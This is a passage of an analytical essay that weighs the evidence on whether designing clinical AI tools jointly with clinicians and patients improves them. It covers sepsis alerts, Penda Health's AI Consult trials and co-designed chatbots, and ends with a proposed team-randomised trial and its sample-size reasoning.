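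These results apply only loosely to AI. The 13 projects mostly designed care services, all of them with healthcare professionals and with patients or their advocates, and the review does not describe any joint decisions about training data. It also included comparisons with usual care, in which a programme may do better because of what it provides, regardless of who designed it. The results still offer a warning for AI, because Sumner and colleagues found that co-design made services more relevant, usable and acceptable but did not reliably improve health.

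Reviews of digital health tools provide little of the missing evidence. Duffy, Boroumandzad and colleagues, in *Examining Challenges to Co-Design Digital Health Interventions With End Users*, analysed 171 studies but excluded randomised trials, reasoning that trials pay little attention to how users took part in the design. Only 15 of the studies covered tools meant mainly for health professionals.

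### Three sepsis alerts built with hospital staff

Between 2018 and 2022, Duke, Johns Hopkins and UC San Diego each began using a sepsis alert that their own clinicians and data scientists had worked on. The alerts predate much of today's AI, but they are still among the few tools with published results for patients.

Duke's Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. The team settled on a local definition of sepsis and assigned specialist nurses to watch the scores and phone the doctor in charge. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the project, found that the nurses did a lot of unplanned work, such as judging when to call a busy doctor and how to phrase the warning. Duke has published much more about how it built the tool than about whether patients did better, while the other two hospitals published data on patient deaths.

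| Hospital and tool | Comparison | Deaths in hospital | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, TREWS | 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals: those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours against the rest | 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation | Staff may respond sooner when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet |
| UC San Diego, COMPOSER | 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments, before and after the alerts began | 1.9 percentage points lower than expected | Under five months of follow-up, and other changes in care at the same time |

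Both research teams adjusted for differences between patients, and both results are encouraging. But the Johns Hopkins study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts didn't, rather than hospitals with and without the tool, and a ward that responds quickly to alerts probably does other things quickly too. The San Diego study avoids this problem by comparing time periods, but it has no hospital that went without the alert over the same months.

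Even a perfect comparison would have measured the combined effect of the model, the way alerts were shown, the training, and someone whose job was to respond, because each hospital introduced them together. At Duke, an experienced nurse watching the emergency department might have caught more sepsis even with a mediocre score. To find out what the collaboration added, a hospital would need to keep the same alerts, training and staff but use a model that engineers had built alone. The first Epic Sepsis Model, which did badly in some outside tests, doesn't provide that comparison because its patients, definitions of sepsis and evaluators were different.

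### Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a jointly designed tool much more rigorously. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of Penda's care. The tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the record during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it.

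Penda changed the design in response to clinicians' reactions. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves and did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new one run automatically. The team first considered checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so the team moved the check to the moment a clinician finishes a section of the record. It added the green tick because people were waiting to see whether a warning was coming. The team also fixed the tool's slowness, which engineers could have found in a server log, but they could not have learned from a log that clinicians felt awkward about taking back a plan.

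*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

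These results reflect both the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left only slightly fewer of the problems unresolved than clinicians who didn't see them. Penda then added weekly coaching, "peer champions" in each clinic and reports ranking clinicians against their colleagues. After that, Korom and colleagues report, the tool's effect grew. Designing the tool with clinicians was evidently not enough to make them act on it, although the team was also still improving the tool during that first month.

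*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of an almost identical tool. The trial began four days after the first study ended, and its main outcome was patients' recovery.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2025) | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
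| Extra encouragement to use it | Coaching, champions and rankings | None |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; no significant difference |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also helped with the analysis | Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* |

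The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. This can happen when clinics contribute unequally to the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of those seen without it. If failures were more common at clinics that supplied a larger share of the patients seen with the tool, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

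Expert reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, the reviewers considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the reviewers thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

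Ratings may have improved while recovery stayed similar because reviewers in both studies judged care from the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better. Another possible reason is that most primary care patients recover anyway, so there were few failures to prevent. Some clinicians in the second study's control group may also have used the tool during the first study and kept habits they learned from it, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

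Neither study can show whether designing the tool jointly made it better, because both compared clinicians who had the jointly designed tool with clinicians who had no tool. Neither tested a version that engineers had designed alone. Penda also did not train the model, but gave OpenAI's GPT-4o local guidelines and examples of green, yellow and red cases. Its clinicians therefore influenced thresholds, examples and timing. These choices are similar to some decisions about training data but are much easier to reverse.

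### Co-designed chatbots in China

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing co-design itself. It reports a trial of a chatbot developed with patients, nurses, doctors, community health workers and administrators. The chatbot interviews patients before they see a specialist and sends the specialist a report. In the trial, which had 2,069 patients, consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Including the time spent reading reports, specialists saved about 1.1 minutes per patient. The comparison group's reports gave only age and sex, so the trial shows that a detailed report works better than almost no report.

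Before the trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which the co-designed chatbot did better than the same model after additional training on local conversations between doctors and patients. Tao and colleagues conclude that designing with local people is more effective than passively collecting their data. That may be right, but "additional" suggests that the second version was co-designed too. If so, the simulation shows that training on the local conversations made the model worse, and it doesn't show whether co-design helped. The result is still useful for choosing training data. Doctors with four minutes per patient skip questions, and a model trained on their conversations may learn to skip them too.

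The same research group also ran a trial of a chatbot for people with little access to doctors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, developed it with 20 patients and carers and 16 community health workers. Older users wanted to speak instead of type, and the engineers made the chatbot work on poor connections after a pilot in mountainous areas, where only four of ten consultations were completed. In the trial, 2,113 people used the chatbot, half of them after watching short training videos. Those who saw the videos scored higher on awareness of their health needs (2.95 against 2.34). Both groups used the co-designed chatbot, so the trial tested the effect of the videos, although Li and colleagues present the result as support for co-design.

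### Token participation and its costs

Some critics doubt that participation changes much. Engineers can decide what to predict, build the model, consult a few nurses only about the colour of the alert, and then advertise the tool as "developed with nurses". Rambach and colleagues warn that projects can use feedback in this way to justify choices they have already made. Sumner and colleagues list passive participation, power imbalances and unrepresentative groups among the common problems in co-design. Token participation may be worse than none, because a hospital that reads that claim may check the tool less carefully.

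Genuine participation takes a lot of clinicians' time. Five clinicians meeting for two hours every fortnight would spend a combined 260 hours a year, enough for about 1,400 consultations at the 11 minutes that a typical visit took in the Penda trial. If they do this unpaid on top of their shifts, the people who can spare the time will shape the tool, and they are more likely to be senior doctors than night nurses.

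People also stop contributing when they don't benefit. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes a chatbot for cataract patients. Seven experts checked its answers over 24 weeks, and their corrections went into its knowledge base. Its accuracy and completeness improved by 19%. But the experts often ignored questions about individual patients, because those answers could not be reused to reduce their future workload. Different doctors also added conflicting advice, so a team would need a rule for settling disagreements.

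The simplest way to address cost is to pay people or give them protected time. Rambach and colleagues found that only five of the 37 projects reported doing so. Payment makes it easier for junior staff to take part, but others may still ignore their views.

*Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration* (Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes MARVIN, a Canadian chatbot for people with HIV. The team published a table of what patients and researchers each decided at every stage, which is more informative than a claim of "partnership" because it shows which decisions patients did not control. In the first stage, patients in focus groups described how they would use a chatbot and what they preferred, while the researchers mainly listened. Later, patients on the design committee checked the content and voted on changes to how the chatbot worked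 for users, and the team kept a log of decisions. Jaiswal and colleagues recommend fair pay and shared decision-making power from the start. Voting has a limit, though, because a committee can easily overlook people who never started using the product. Women were under-represented among MARVIN's early users, partly, the team suspects, because the chatbot required Facebook Messenger.

Reporting rules could make token participation easier to spot. *Consensus-based reporting guideline for participatory development and evaluation of digital health interventions* (Weirauch, Mainz and colleagues, 2026) lists 68 items that such projects should report, including the level of participation. A panel agreed on the items through a Delphi process. It began with 66 experts from 23 countries, but only 35 voted in the second round and ten attended the final workshop. Five of the original 66 worked in healthcare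 provision, but none of the final ten did. The checklist may still be good, and if journals required it, a team that had only asked users about colours would have to say so.

Another argument for participation doesn't depend on better results. Participatory design comes partly from a democratic tradition in which people have a right to influence the technology that changes their work. On this view, nurses should have a say in an alert that will interrupt them all night, even if the engineers could have built an equally accurate one without them. This is a reasonable position, but a hospital that accepts it still needs to test whether joint decisions have made the model safer before telling patients that they have.

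### A trial that compares teams

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that isolates the effect of joint decisions. It would need to keep everything else the same, as Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, did for a different question. They compared a chatbot that follows a structured interview with a simpler one built on the same language model, so the model itself could not explain the difference. A trial of joint decisions could hold the raw data constant in the same way:

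1. The organisers collect records from several hospitals and set aside records from others that no team will see.
2. They form teams at random from a pool of volunteers, then randomly assign each team to make decisions jointly or leave them to engineers.
3. Every team gets the same raw records, the same aim (such as warning of deterioration within a day), the same computing power and AI tools, and the same number of paid hours.
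4. Each team chooses its target, patients, variables and labels, cleans the data, trains a model and sets an alert threshold.
5. Evaluators who don't know how each team worked test all the models at the unseen hospitals.

In the joint teams, the target, exclusions and labelling rules would take effect only if the clinicians and the person responsible for data policy approved them. Otherwise, the trial would test consultation instead of shared decisions. The engineer-only teams would need extra engineers to match the joint teams' hours, because a larger team might do better whatever its members' professions. A third group, in which clinicians advise but can't block anything, would show whether the power to block decisions adds any benefit beyond good advice.

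The organisers would also have to choose a fair way to compare the models. If one team predicts transfers to intensive care and another predicts emergency calls, each model will score best against its own target. An independent panel could review charts from the unseen hospitals and decide which patients had deteriorated, but its clinicians might share the joint teams' assumptions. It would help to report deaths and cardiac arrests as well, since those depend much less on clinical opinion. The organisers could measure data quality by having reviewers check a random sample of each team's labels. They could measure how ward staff use the alerts by showing them the alerts in a simulation.

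#### Why the number of teams matters

The sample size should be the number of teams, because each team makes its decisions once and every patient's score depends on them. The unseen hospitals could supply hundreds of thousands of patients, but testing a model on more patients only shows more precisely how good that model is, not whether the next joint team would build one as good. In Glasgow, models trained on different consultants' ratings of the same 60 cases often disagreed, so results could differ greatly even between teams that work in the same way.

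If teams in each group produce models whose true AUCs vary with a standard deviation of τ, and s is the error in measuring one model's AUC, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between two groups of k teams is roughly

SE = √[2(τ² + s²) / k].

More patients reduce s but leave τ unchanged. If τ is 0.03 and s is 0.005, the standard error with one team in each group is 0.043, and an unlimited number of patients would lower it only to 0.042. Adding teams lowers it much more. The last column of this table gives the smallest true difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

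| Teams in each group | Standard error | Smallest difference in AUC it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 37 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The values of τ and s are guesses, and the formula is too optimistic for very small groups, but the pattern would hold for other values. HACHI had one team for each task, so it could not have answered the question however many patients it included. Agweyu and colleagues faced a similar problem in Kenya. Clinicians could not realistically use the tool for one patient and not the next without carrying over what they had learned, so the researchers randomised 103 clinicians and accounted for the similarity between patients of the same clinician.

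A trial with 74 teams would be large but feasible. If each of the 37 joint teams had three members who were not engineers, and each of them worked 40 hours, they would work 4,440 hours in total. The organisers could begin with 20 teams to estimate τ.

Measuring patients' health would be much harder. Hospitals would have to use models from both groups, with the same training and staffing, and track patients' outcomes. If 2% of patients had a bad outcome, as in Kenya, detecting a fall to 1.8% would take about 146,000 patients if their outcomes were independent, and more because they wouldn't be. That stage would be worth running only if the joint teams had first built clearly better models, and preferably on wards where bad outcomes are more common than in a primary care clinic.
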